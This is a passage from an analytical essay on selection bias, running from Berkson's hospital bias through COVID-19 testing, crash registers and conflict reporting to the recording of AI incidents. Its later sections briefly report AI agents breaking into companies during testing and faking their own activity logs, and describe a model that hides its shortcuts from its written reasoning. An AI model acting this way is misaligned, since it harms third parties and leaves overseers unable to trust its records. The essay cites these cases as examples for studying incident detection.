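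A similar bias appeared in a study of malaria and salmonella in children. *Admission rate bias*, an entry in the online reference work Catalog of Bias, describes how Krumkamp and colleagues compared children who had a salmonella infection with two control groups. Malaria appeared to protect against salmonella when the controls had no bacterial infection (odds ratio 0.4), but to raise the risk when they had some other bacterial infection (odds ratio 1.9). Malaria itself sends children to hospital, so it was probably common in the first control group. Other evidence suggests that malaria does make salmonella infection more likely, which supports the higher figure. Even that figure could be too low, because malaria may also make children more prone to the infections in the second control group.

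The malaria study shows that the choice of controls can greatly change the result. But it included only children from the hospital, so it can't show which result is right. To find that out, researchers have to measure the same association in a hospital and in the population it serves.

### The test in household surveys

In 1974, Sartwell reviewed studies that compare patients with controls and remarked that the practical importance of Berkson's bias "has not been established". *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias* (Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues, 1978) was the first real test. It used household surveys that asked random samples of the general population about their illnesses and their use of health care, including recent hospital stays. The researchers could therefore calculate how strongly two conditions went together, first among everyone surveyed and then among only those who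 had been in hospital during the previous six months.

Sackett, one of the four researchers, published the counts for two pairs of conditions in *Bias in Analytic Research* (1979), a catalogue of research biases. The survey covered 2,784 people, 257 of whom had been in hospital.

| | Surveyed | Had been in hospital | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory disease and disease of the bones or joints | 17 | 5 | 29% |
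| Respiratory disease only | 207 | 15 | 7% |
| Disease of the bones or joints only | 184 | 18 | 10% |
| Neither | 2,376 | 219 | 9% |

In the whole survey, respiratory disease and disease of the bones or joints (the survey's category was "bones and organs of movement") were almost unrelated, with an odds ratio of 1.06. Among the people who had been in hospital, the odds ratio was 4.06.

| | Surveyed | Had been in hospital | Share |
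|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic or metabolic disease and fatigue | 13 | 1 | 8% |
| Allergic or metabolic disease only | 136 | 21 | 15% |
| Fatigue only | 127 | 27 | 21% |
| Neither | 2,508 | 208 | 8% |

Here the distortion went the other way. People with an allergic or metabolic disease were more likely than others to complain of fatigue, with an odds ratio of 1.89. Among those who had been in hospital, the odds ratio was 0.37, so an investigator with data only on hospital patients would have found these diseases associated with less fatigue.

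These reversals depend on very few people. If one person with both respiratory and bone or joint disease had been in hospital instead of five, the odds ratio among the hospitalised would have been 0.8. If five people with both an allergic or metabolic disease and fatigue had been in hospital instead of one, there would have been almost no distortion. A rough 95% interval for the selection bias factor runs from 1.4 to 10 for the respiratory pair and from 0.03 to 1.4 for the fatigue pair, so chance alone could explain the fatigue result. The respiratory result is harder to attribute to chance, but Sackett chose both pairs to illustrate the bias, and anyone who searches enough pairs will find some that differ by luck. Two chosen examples also do not show how often the odds ratio in the hospital was about right.

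Another difficulty is that the interviews about illnesses took place after the hospital stay. If doctors discovered a second illness while treating the first, the survey would show the same pattern as if having two illnesses had led to the stay.

If the respiratory result is real, it does not fit Berkson's mechanism very well, because that mechanism gives patients a separate chance of admission for each disease. In the survey, people with only respiratory disease or only bone or joint disease were about as likely to have been in hospital as people with neither, so separate chances would predict a similar share for people with both. Their actual share was three times as high. A possible reason, according to the 1986 analysis, is that a doctor may admit a patient with two conditions when either alone would have been treated at home. The analysis suggests that such decisions may create more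 bias than the probabilities Berkson combined. Because doctors consider the conditions together, their decisions can also reverse the direction of the bias that independent chances would produce.

Autopsy data can also show this bias, because they include only people who have died. In *The Berkson bias in action*, Conn, Snyder and Atterbury (1979) report a finding by the statistician Mainland that two deadly diseases occur together less often at autopsy than their frequencies in the population would suggest. They examined bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart, and cirrhosis of the liver in light of this finding. Taube (2021), in *Observations by a statistical watchdog*, recalls that Professor Henschen, an eminent pathologist, claimed from autopsy data that people with hardened arteries were less likely to have cancer. Taube and the physician Willem van der Linden showed with a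 numerical example that different risks of death could produce this pattern even if the two diseases were unrelated among the living. The autopsy data therefore didn't support Henschen's claim, but the claim could still be true, since neither he nor they had data on the living.

### Why many hospital studies escape

Some statisticians think warnings about Berkson's bias have gone too far. As early as 1954, Kraus complained of "oversuspiciousness" about hospital data in *The Use of Hospital Data*. The immediate issue was whether cigarettes cause lung cancer. Much of the evidence came from hospitals, where lung cancer patients were more likely to be smokers than other patients.

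Kraus accepted Berkson's argument for pairs of diseases that both bring people to hospital. But nobody goes to hospital *because* they smoke, so a smoker with lung cancer has the same chance of admission as a non-smoker with the same lung cancer. In Kraus's example, 60% of a population smoke, half of those with lung cancer are in hospital, and one in 200 of the others is there with a disease used for comparison. People with lung cancer are therefore a hundred times as likely to be in the hospital data as the others. Smokers still make up 60% of both hospital groups, because smoking itself has no effect on admission.

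In *A structural approach to Berkson's fallacy and a guide to a history of opinions about it*, Snoep, Morabia and colleagues (2014) extend the defence to characteristics that do bring people to hospital. They argue that the bias cannot arise when the cases are newly diagnosed and enter hospital for the disease under study, and that it has had little practical effect on epidemiology.

In Berkson's example, the false association between diabetes and gallbladder disease came entirely from diabetics and eye patients who were in hospital only because of their gallbladders. It disappears if we count only the diabetics admitted for diabetes and the eye patients admitted for their eyes, whether or not they had another reason for admission. For the diabetics, that is 5% of the 3,000 with gallbladder disease and 5% of the 97,000 without it, or 150 and 4,850 people. For the eye patients, it is 20% of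 29,700 and 20% of 960,300, or 5,940 and 192,060. The share with gallbladder disease is 3% in both groups, so the odds ratio is 1.

New diagnoses help because a chronic disease stays on a patient's record. Someone who has had diabetes for twenty years may enter hospital for many reasons, and each stay adds a "diabetic patient" to the count. With a new case, it is easier to establish that the disease itself led to the admission. Taube describes a related problem that counting new cases also avoids. A list of everyone in hospital on a given day contains too many serious cases, because seriously ill patients stay longer. Catalog of Bias also recommends counting new cases and excluding patients who came in for another disease.

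The controls have to meet a similar condition. In another of Kraus's imaginary populations, 80% of lung cancer patients smoke, compared with 60% of everyone else, so smoking is truly associated with lung cancer. But smoking also contributes to some of the diseases in the control group, so 81% of the controls smoke and the association disappears. Kraus thought this mistake could only hide a real effect of smoking, since smoking was unlikely to protect anyone against the control diseases. The same problem may have affected later research on bladder cancer. Catalog of Bias reports that researchers found very little association with smoking, a known cause of the disease, and then noticed that both their patients and their controls smoked much more than the general population.

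It can be hard to tell whether a characteristic affects who gets examined. Several studies linked oestrogens, which women took after the menopause, to cancer of the lining of the womb. Oestrogens can cause bleeding, which leads doctors to look for cancer. Kraus's reasoning doesn't account for this, because it treats hospital data as safe for characteristics that, like smoking or taking a pill, are not diseases. Sackett reports that Horwitz and Feinstein compared two sets of records at one institution. The odds ratio between oestrogens and the cancer was 9.8 in a register of tumours and 1.7 among women who had undergone a surgical examination or removal of the womb.

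It would be wrong to take 1.7 as the true value. Most of the women in the second set had come in with bleeding, and the cancer causes bleeding too:

oestrogens → bleeding ← cancer

Analysing only women examined for bleeding therefore conditions on a collider, which can hide a real effect. The tumour register may exaggerate the effect, and the surgical records may understate it. Sackett did not settle whether the stricter comparison had removed too much.

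The sceptics have a good case when a study compares new cases of a serious disease with controls who have unrelated diseases, and looks at a habit that does not affect admission. Much of the research on the causes of cancer has this design. Researchers achieve it by deciding in advance which patients to accept, which people who analyse records that others collected for other purposes often cannot do.

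The same defence would apply to an AI incident database only if each failure were recorded because of that failure alone, through a channel equally likely to record it whether or not the factor under study is present. Suppose an analyst asks whether well-known companies supply a larger share of the systems that recommend wrong drug doses than of the systems that leak patients' data. The comparison is sound if pharmacists report the same fraction of wrong doses whichever company made the system, and privacy officers' reporting of leaks doesn't depend on the company either. Pharmacists may report a far larger fraction of failures than privacy officers do, because that difference cancels out, like the hundredfold difference in Kraus's hospital.

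The defence fails if reporters who follow a well-known company also find wrong doses that no pharmacist reported. These entries correspond to the diabetics who came in with gallbladder disease, because the company's fame brought the failures into the database. The same applies to a second failure that investigators find only because they were already looking into a first one at the same company. To exclude such entries, the analyst would need to know how each failure was discovered. Even then, the defence works only if the remaining way of discovering failures doesn't favour any company.

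### COVID-19: testing as the filter

Early research on COVID-19 was very different from the studies that the sceptics defend. Tests were scarce, and researchers could usually study only people who got one, entered hospital or volunteered. Griffith and colleagues discuss how this affects research into whether health workers fall more severely ill than other people. There was some reason to think they do, because their work exposes them to more virus.

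In simplified form, British policy until late April 2020 was to test front-line health workers whatever their symptoms, and everyone else only if they were ill enough for hospital. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 health workers and 10,000 other people have the virus, and that the health workers are twice as likely to become severely ill. Suppose also, to be generous, that one in twenty of the mild cases among the others gets a test.

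| People with the virus | Severe | Mild | Share severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers (all tested) | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Others, all | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Others, tested | 500 | 475 | 51% |

The true odds ratio between being a health worker and severe illness is 2.1. Among people who test positive it is 0.11, so work that raises the risk appears protective. Press coverage can make the failures of well-known companies look mild in the same way. Griffith and colleagues expect a similar effect in communities that public health messages failed to reach. If people there get tested only when they are very ill, those who test positive will seem to be at unusually high risk.

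The example is hypothetical, but Griffith and colleagues also checked how selective COVID-19 testing was in practice. They used UK Biobank, a long-running study of British volunteers, which had data on 486,967 people, of whom only 1,410 had a recorded test at the time. They checked 2,556 characteristics and found that 811 of them (32%) were associated with getting a test. Their threshold should keep false alarms to about 5% of the associations found, so chance would explain roughly 40 of the 811.

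The list included frailty, medicines, air pollution, income and social position, blood pressure, diet and psychological traits. A genetic measure of ancestry had one of the strongest associations, and members of ethnic minorities were less likely to report a test. In a study that used the tested volunteers to explain ethnic differences in infection, ancestry would therefore already have affected who was in the sample.

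These figures show that the conditions for collider bias were widespread, but not how large the bias was for any particular characteristic. Many of the 811 characteristics overlap, since frail people also take more medicines and have higher blood pressure. More importantly, nobody knew which of the 485,000 untested volunteers had the virus, so nobody could calculate the four probabilities that determine the bias.

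When the selection probabilities are unknown, researchers can still work out which values would be enough to produce a published result. Griffith and colleagues did this for a report that smokers seemed to be protected from COVID-19. In their calculation, about 27% of the general population smoked, but only 5% of the sample did. They assumed that smoking had no effect on infection and tried many combinations of selection probabilities. In 40% of them, smoking appeared either to double the odds of infection or to halve them. That percentage depends on the range of combinations they tried, so it is not the probability that the smoking result was false, but it does show that selection can create an apparent effect this large without extreme assumptions. Kraus's argument that habits are safe to study in hospital data doesn't help much here, because smoking doesn't have to affect testing to cause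 the bias. It is enough that health workers, who got most of the early tests, smoke more or less than other people.

Studies of who becomes severely ill after infection have a further filter, because they can include only people who have caught the virus. Within that group, risk factors for infection become associated with each other, so one of them can appear to protect people from severe illness. For example, if crowded work and poor health both make infection more likely, infected people in crowded jobs will tend to be healthier than other infected people, and will recover better for that reason.

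### The blood pressure drugs

The closest thing to a real test in the COVID-19 data concerns ACE inhibitors, a common type of drug for high blood pressure. Early in the pandemic, some people worried that these drugs made patients more susceptible to the virus. Researchers looked for an effect among users of a British smartphone app, launched in March 2020, in which the public recorded their medicines, symptoms and test results.

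| Sample and outcome | Odds ratio for ACE inhibitors |
|---|---|
| Early app users, infection judged by symptoms | above 4 |
| Later and larger group of app users, infection judged by symptoms | about 2 |
| App users who had a test, infection judged by the result | slightly below 1, no clear association |

The figure of about 2 was already adjusted for age, sex, weight, diabetes and heart disease. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the three samples were selected in different ways. The app's own researchers calculated that selective participation alone could explain the association.

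Griffith and colleagues suggest that people on these drugs, who knew they were at high risk, were more eager to use the app, and that people with symptoms were more likely to remember to report. To create a false odds ratio of 4, these two effects would have to reinforce each other, which could happen if patients on the drugs were especially likely to sign up once they felt ill. Jiang and Ding proved that if each effect made participation more likely without reinforcing the other, the bias would normally be downward. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge that the effects on participation are complicated, and that people with severe symptoms may have been too ill to report anything.

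Besides selection, the measure of infection also changed, from symptoms in the first two estimates to a test in the third. ACE inhibitors often cause a dry cough, which is also a symptom of COVID-19, so some people who reported an infection may have been reporting a side effect. This could explain why the association vanished when infection was measured by a test. It explains the fall from above 4 to about 2 less well, since both those estimates relied on symptoms.

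Later studies used medical records, which do not depend on who downloads an app. *Renin-angiotensin system inhibitors and susceptibility to COVID-19 in patients with hypertension* followed general practice patients who took either ACE inhibitors or another type of blood pressure drug. After the researchers matched the two groups on other characteristics, 83 people on ACE inhibitors and 85 on the other drugs developed suspected or confirmed COVID-19. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast new cases appear in two groups, was 0.92, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 1.26. This rules out an increase in risk close to a doubling. A systematic review, *Angiotensin-converting enzyme inhibitors and angiotensin-receptor blockers and the risk of COVID-19 infection*, also found no significant association with infection among studies that adjusted for other differences between patients.

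The largest of these studies, *Risk of severe COVID-19 disease with ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers*, covered 8.3 million patients in England but still had to rely on tests for one of its results. It found a hazard ratio of 0.71 for a confirmed diagnosis (confidence interval 0.67 to 0.74). The drugs may have protected people, or patients who took them may have avoided company more carefully or got fewer tests when they had mild symptoms. The large sample makes the interval narrow but doesn't show which explanation is right. Admission to intensive care depends much less on who got a test for a mild illness, and the hazard ratio for that outcome was 0.89 (0.75 to 1.06).

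## What have fatal-crash and conflict records shown?

Lists of severe crashes and violent attacks resemble AI incident databases more closely than hospital records do, because events are usually listed for doing enough damage or attracting enough attention. Research on crashes shows how selection by severity can hide a real danger or make a protective factor look harmful. A comparison of news reports with military records in Afghanistan directly measures selection by publicity.

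### Who was at fault in a severe crash

Road safety data describe drivers who crashed, but usually not the drunk and sober drivers who got home safely, which makes it hard to measure how much alcohol raises the risk of causing a severe crash. A *responsibility analysis* instead compares drivers who were at fault in a crash with drivers who were in a crash but not at fault. Drivers who weren't at fault are assumed to end up in crashes more or less at random, so they should be drunk about as often as drivers in general.

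Dufournet (2018), in *Magnitude of selection bias in road safety epidemiology, a primer*, examined what happens to this method when the data include only severe crashes, as they usually do. The argument starts from these arrows:

alcohol → driving fault → severe crash

alcohol → high speed → severe crash

high speed → driving fault

The model treats speed and fault as separate variables. Speed makes a fault more likely, but it also makes a crash more severe even when the driver is not at fault. Innocent drivers are therefore more likely to appear in the data if they were going fast. Drunk drivers tend to go faster, so the innocent drivers in the data are drunk more often than drivers in general. Because these innocent drivers are the comparison group, alcohol looks less dangerous than it is.

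To see how large the error could be, Dufournet turned the arrows into three equations. Without their interaction terms, they are:

log odds of high speed = α₀ + αX × exposure + αW × confounder

log odds of a fault = β₀ + βX × exposure + βV × high speed + βW × confounder

log odds of a severe crash = γ₀ + γF × fault + γV × high speed + γW × confounder

The exposure is alcohol or another drug, and the confounder is a characteristic such as being young. Each coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so a coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and one of 3 multiplies them by 20. Dufournet assumed that half of all drivers go fast and that faults and severe crashes are very rare. The exposure and high speed each multiply the odds of a fault by 2.7, and a fault multiplies the odds of a severe crash by 55. The coefficient for the exposure's effect on speed (αX) ranges from −3 to 3, and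 the coefficient for speed's effect on severe crashes (γV) is 0, 1.5 or 3.

Because faults and severe crashes are rare, the result comes down to a simple division:

estimated odds ratio ≈ true odds ratio / K

Here K is a ratio of two recording probabilities, the chance that an exposed driver who commits no fault is in a severe crash divided by the same chance for an unexposed driver. If αX and γV are both 3, then 81.8% of exposed drivers go fast, compared with 18.2% of unexposed drivers, and K is (0.818 × 20 + 0.182) / (0.182 × 20 + 0.818), or 3.7. Half of the drivers in the model are exposed, but 79% of the drivers in severe crashes who commit no fault are exposed.

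The following table gives the approximate results of these equations when γV is 3 and the confounder does not affect speed.

| Effect of the exposure on the odds of high speed | True odds ratio | Estimated odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Divides them by 20 | 0.65 | 2.4 |
| Divides them by 7.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| None | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Multiplies them by 7.4 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| Multiplies them by 20 | 11 | 3.1 |

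The true odds ratio varies widely, while the estimate barely changes. The comparison misses nearly all of the effect that the exposure has through speed, so the estimate mostly reflects the exposure's direct effect on faults, which the model sets at 2.7. In the top row, the drug slows drivers so much that it prevents more severe crashes than it causes, yet it appears to more than double the risk.

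Across all the settings, Dufournet reports estimates that are too low or too high by a factor of one to five. The sign can reverse once αX reaches −2, at which point the exposure cuts the odds of high speed to about a seventh. There is no bias if the exposure doesn't affect speed, or if speed doesn't affect whether a crash is severe.

Comparing drivers of the same age doesn't solve the problem. If a more moderate exposure multiplies the odds of high speed by 2.7, and γV is still 3, K is 1.57 for everyone when age does not affect speed. If being young multiplies the odds of high speed by 20, K falls to 1.19 among young drivers and rises to 1.87 among the rest. Most young drivers in this scenario go fast anyway, so alcohol can add little. But if alcohol has an especially strong effect on how fast young people drive, K can rise to about 2.1 for them. If alcohol seems more dangerous in one age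 group, that might only reflect a difference in the bias.

Dufournet calculated all these figures by choosing probabilities and comparing the odds ratios that followed from them, without observing any drivers. A fivefold error requires very strong effects, and nobody has shown that real crash data contain an error that large.

Dufournet uses the direction of the bias to reassess a French study of fatal crashes. In that study, drivers under the influence of alcohol had 17.8 times the risk of being responsible for the crash (interval 12.1 to 26.1), compared with 1.65 times for cannabis (1.16 to 2.34). If alcohol makes people drive faster, its true effect is larger than estimated, so the study's conclusion that alcohol is the bigger problem still holds.

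The cannabis figure is less certain, because researchers have not established how cannabis affects speed. If it has no effect on speed, selection by severity does not bias the estimate. But if cannabis cut the odds of high speed by 63% and high speed multiplied the odds of a severe crash by 20, K would be 0.64, and a reported odds ratio of 1.65 would correspond to a true one of only about 1.05.

Someone studying AI incidents might similarly compare incidents in which the system made the mistake with incidents in which the user did. To test whether systems that act without approval make more mistakes, they would use the second group to estimate how common such systems are. But when a system acts without approval, a user's mistake can also do more damage before anyone stops it. Such systems would then be too common in the second group, like the drunk drivers.

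### Seat belts and the lives missing from the register

Seat belt use directly affects which crashes are in the data. The American register of fatal crashes includes only crashes in which someone died. If a driver alone in a car hits a tree and is saved by a seat belt, the crash never enters the register. Every lone driver in the register who hit a tree died, whether belted or not, so these records can't show whether belts work.

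Crashes between two cars contain more information, but it is still distorted. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 belted and 10,000 unbelted drivers each collide with another car. A belt cuts a driver's chance of dying from 10% to 4%, and the other car's driver dies in 5% of the crashes, independently.

| | Belted | Unbelted |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in a collision | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Drivers who died | 400 | 1,000 |
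| Collisions in the register (either driver died) | 880 | 1,450 |
| Share of drivers in the register who died | 45% | 69% |
| Collisions in which the other driver died | 500 | 500 |
| Share of drivers in those collisions who died | 4% | 10% |

The belt reduces the risk of death by 60%. In the register as a whole, the reduction appears to be only 34%, because most of the survivors are missing and more of them wore belts.

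In *Sample Selection In The Estimation Of Air Bag And Seat Belt Effectiveness*, Levitt and Porter (2001) used data on real crashes but kept only those in which someone in a different vehicle died. Such a crash would be in the register whether or not the driver under study survived, so that driver's belt no longer affects which crashes the analyst sees. The last two rows of the table illustrate this solution, which restores the correct reduction of 60% in the example.

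With this restriction, Levitt and Porter found seat belts to be more effective, and air bags less effective, than earlier studies had reported. The seat belt result is expected from the example, since the missing survivors make a protective device look weaker. The air bag result is in the opposite direction, so something else must have contributed to it.

Earlier studies may have used other methods with other errors, or cars with air bags may have differed from the rest. If they were heavier, for instance, people in the other car would have died more often, and the register would have included more crashes that the driver with the air bag survived. Suppose that an air bag does nothing, but the other driver dies in 10% of collisions with a car that has one and in 5% of collisions with a car that doesn't. In the register, 53% of drivers with air bags would be dead, compared with 69% of drivers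 without them, so air bags would seem to save lives. Looking only at crashes in which the other driver died removes this error too.

In the invented example, the restriction leaves only 70 of the register's 1,400 deaths among the drivers under study, so chance has a much larger effect on the result. It also excludes single-car crashes, so the analyst has to assume that belts work about as well in those. The method further assumes that a driver's belt has no effect on the people in the other car, which would be wrong if wearing a belt made drivers more reckless. It also doesn't remove confounding. If people who wear belts also tend to drive safer cars, they will survive more often partly for that reason.

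Correcting for selection doesn't always change the conclusion. Levitt (2005) used American data on fatal crashes from 1975 to 2003 to compare child safety seats with seat belts. The seats were no better at preventing deaths among children aged two to six, with or without a correction for selection. If two devices save equally many lives, they also keep equally many crashes out of the data, so the missing crashes can't make one look better than the other. But if one device saves more lives, the missing crashes can make its advantage look smaller, so the correction was worth doing.

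To apply the sampling solution to AI, a study would use failures that were discovered for a reason the suspected risk factor could not influence. For example, after a serious failure at one hospital, a regulator might inspect the same kind of software at every hospital in the region. If the inspectors looked equally hard everywhere, the discovery of failures at the other hospitals would not depend on how famous the software suppliers were. The study would have to leave out the failure that prompted the inspections.

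### Mobile phones and reports of violence

Publicity affects the study of war in much the same way. *Technology and Collective Action* (Pierskalla and Hollenbach, 2013) found that, as mobile phone networks were spreading across Africa, places with coverage had more violent conflict. According to Popular Science's *Can The Expansion Of Cell Phone Coverage Lead To Violent Conflict?*, the study divided the continent into squares about 21 miles across, and coverage was associated with a 50% to nearly 300% increase in the probability of a conflict event. Phones could plausibly have this effect because they help armed groups organise.

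They also help journalists to hear about attacks, and the data on violence came largely from news reports:

phone coverage → report of an attack ← attack

If nobody reports an attack in a place without phone coverage, the place appears peaceful in the researcher's data. Coverage would then be associated with violence even if it had no effect on how often people fought.

Dafoe and Lyall (2015), in *From cell phones to conflict?*, noticed that results differed by data source. Three studies based on news reports had found more violence where there was phone coverage, but Shapiro and Weidmann, in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, used military reports from Iraq and found less. This contrast fits the suspicion that phone coverage makes violence more likely to be reported, but doesn't prove it, since phones may have had different effects in Iraq and in Africa. In Iraq, for example, they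 may have made it easier for residents to inform on insurgents.

Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, ran a better test by using both kinds of data for the same war, in Afghanistan. Weidmann started with a database that the paper describes as almost complete, in which American and allied forces logged insurgent attacks. Weidmann checked which of these attacks had appeared in the international news and whether phone coverage made that more likely, then estimated the effect of phone coverage on violence twice, first with the attacks in the news and then with all the attacks in the military database.

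Cellphone coverage made an attack more likely to appear in the news. It also seemed to increase violence in the news data, but it had no effect in the military data. According to Dafoe and Lyall, only about 30% of the fatal attacks that insurgents started had reached the news, and attacks were also more likely to be reported if they killed many people or happened near a town. With so many attacks missing, uneven reporting could easily have created the association between cellphone coverage and violence.

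The article's abstract attributes the apparent effect only "partly" to reporting. Phones may still have affected the violence in Afghanistan, since finding no effect in the military data does not prove there was none. But the news data alone gave no good reason to think they did.

This conclusion depends on soldiers having logged attacks in the military database equally well with and without phone coverage, which is plausible because they do not rely on the public phone network. In an article for Good Authority, Weidmann also points out that the military did not create the database for publication and that its locations come from GPS, so there was little reason to manipulate them.

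That article describes an earlier comparison of 1,077 deadly clashes that appeared in both the news and the military data. The number of casualties agreed in about half the cases, and neither source had systematically higher numbers. Only about half of the events in the news data were within 15 kilometres of the location in the military data, and the errors were larger in thinly populated areas. A researcher who uses the reported location to look up phone coverage, the factor under study, will therefore sometimes get the wrong value even for attacks that enter the data.

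### Did the same bias explain the African result?

No comparable military database existed for the African study, so Weidmann looked for signs of the bias in the news data themselves. An attack that kills twenty people will make the news with or without phone coverage, but a small one may go unreported if nobody can phone a journalist. If reporting explains the association between phones and violence, the association should weaken as attacks become deadlier. Weidmann sorted the attacks by number of deaths, divided them into overlapping groups, and estimated the effect in each group. The effect declined as the number of deaths rose, which suggested that reporting bias explained much of the original finding.

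Pierskalla and Hollenbach disputed this in a reply. The *Supplementary Appendix for “A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias in Event-Based Violence Data”* (2017) repeats the test in several ways, using both the "best" and the "high" estimate of deaths that the African data contain for each event. When the events of 2008 are ordered by the high estimate and ties are broken at random, the effect declines, as Weidmann found. With the best estimate, the pattern no longer suggests reporting bias. In an analysis that follows the same squares over three years, the effect grows with the number of deaths under either estimate.

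The test distinguishes poorly between small attacks because so many have the same death count. By the best estimate, 161 events in 2008 had no deaths and 164 had one. The high estimate raises the counts for these 325 events to one or two deaths, but the events within each group are still tied. A result that changes with the choice of casualty estimate is weak evidence for either side.

The reply also tested whether phones mattered more in remote places, where journalists would otherwise hear little. They seemed to matter slightly more near the capital, the opposite of what reporting bias would predict, but the estimate was too uncertain to be strong evidence. Dafoe and Lyall cite another news-based study, covering more countries, that found a stronger association in rural areas. According to the appendix, however, the pattern expected from reporting bias would reverse if phones improved reporting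 more in cities, for example because more people there own one.

Pierskalla and Hollenbach instead tested how much underreporting would remove the African result. They added invented attacks to squares without phone coverage, so that the recorded attacks there made up only 95% of the supposed true total, then 90%, and so on down to 75%, repeating this 1,000 times at each level. They regard 75% as the worst case, in which reporting in Africa is the same as in Afghanistan. At that level, the estimated effect of phones was still positive in 86% of the runs that followed squares over three years. When the invented attacks went to squares chosen completely at random, the figure was 66%.

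These simulations don't refute Weidmann's claim that reporting explains *much* of the result, because an effect can stay positive and still become much smaller. The size of the reporting effect in Afghanistan gives a rough idea of how much reporting explains. In the appendix's example, that effect raises the chance of being recorded from 50% to 57%, which implies that phone coverage added about seven percentage points. If 20% to 30% of attacks were recorded without coverage, seven more points would raise the number of recorded attacks by a quarter to a third.

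That would explain most of an apparent 50% increase in violence, but only a small part of an increase of nearly 300%. The African data may also have been less affected by this problem, because the project that compiled them usually draws on more than news media, whereas its Afghan data came only from the news. But foreign journalists may have paid far more attention to Afghanistan than to many African conflicts. Measurements in one country can't settle this, and Vesco, Randahl and colleagues note in *The underreported death toll of wars* (2026) that most attempts to measure reporting bias in conflict data still cover only one country.

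## What decides whether an AI failure is recorded?

Weidmann could check the news from Afghanistan against a nearly complete military log. Nobody keeps such a log of AI failures, so an analyst has to judge the recording probabilities from the way failures reach a database. Mengesha and colleagues divide that path into six filters:

1. Detection: the harm happens and someone can notice it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
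3. Recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: a database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

They also give an example from each extreme. At one, an American chatbot produces something shocking, the exchange spreads on social media, and the company issues a statement, so the failure is easily recorded. At the other, a credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English penalises residents of certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to fight the decision, and no journalist writes about it. Eventually another system replaces the model, and nobody identifies the pattern.

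Moderate differences at each filter compound. A failure with a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters has a 53% chance of entering the database, while one with a 50% chance at each filter has a 1.6% chance.

The odds ratio between two features is still correct if each acts at a different filter, because their effects then multiply. It is more likely to be wrong when both act at the same filter, because their effects there seldom multiply exactly.

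### Noticing the failure and tracing it to AI

People notice a sudden death without looking for it. A wrong credit score is harder to notice, because the applicant sees only a refusal. Detection also depends on how closely the company monitors its system and on whether the victim complains. Suppose that close monitoring reveals half of all failures, an outspoken victim independently reveals half, and 2% surface in some other way. The detection probability is then 76% for failures with both close monitoring and an outspoken victim, 51% for those with only one and 2% for those with neither, so the selection bias factor is 0.06. Among detected failures, victims would seem less outspoken when the system is closely monitored.

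Training can also change how easy a failure is to detect. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them. Someone who counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would then see a large improvement, even though the model took as many shortcuts as before.

People may detect an AI failure without recognizing that an AI caused it. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that AI models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). According to KQED, Hugging Face had noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. If OpenAI had never made the connection, the event might have been recorded as a break-in by an unknown attacker.

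People are more likely to attribute a failure to AI when they can easily see that AI was involved. Anyone can see that a car without a driver is driving itself, but a rejected loan application looks the same whether a model or a clerk rejected it. Autonomy probably matters too. When a person has to approve what a system does, others can blame that person for a mistake, but when a system acts alone, there is no approver to blame. If so, failures of autonomous systems are more likely to be recorded as AI failures, even if these systems fail no more often.

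### Keeping a record and making it public

Failures in regulated sectors are more likely to be recorded, because hospitals and banks have to document much of what they do. Even a well-documented failure can have gaps in its record. Mission Local reports that METR, a research nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face case with another group, said the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The investigation covered 18 days in June and July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators had also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were.

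Once a company has a record, it may have reasons to keep it private. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report helps people prevent the next failure but could help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. Press attention can overcome this reluctance. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, describe a case in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, a request that a company without press coverage would not have received.

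Company filings are a direct measure of how much firms disclose voluntarily. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 of the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated from 2019 to 2026 to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the securities regulator over the following 12 months.

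| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Careless searching probably doesn't explain the low share, because Chincholikar and Chawla reread all the relevant filings for 40 incidents without relying on keywords and found no disclosure they had missed. The low share also doesn't show that companies broke the law. Companies have to tell investors about events that a reasonable investor would consider important, and most AI incidents probably cost a company like Alphabet too little to qualify.

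The incidents that appeared tended to have a large financial effect or formal legal consequences. Zillow reported a loss of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million connected with its robotaxi company, Cruise. This kind of disclosure may depend on how much a failure cost the company, which can be very different from how badly it hurt people. Counting legal consequences, companies disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents (4.8%) and 4 of the 215 limited ones (1.9%). With so few disclosures, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a threefold difference, so its results don't establish whether severity affects disclosure.

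All 307 incidents in the study had received enough publicity to enter the database. The study leaves out failures that the companies kept quiet, and nobody knows how many there were. Publicity may help explain why Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, but these companies also have many users, and the records alone can't separate the two explanations.

### How the two main databases collect cases

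A published report still has to reach a database and fit its definition of an incident. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor collect and screen reports in very different ways.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
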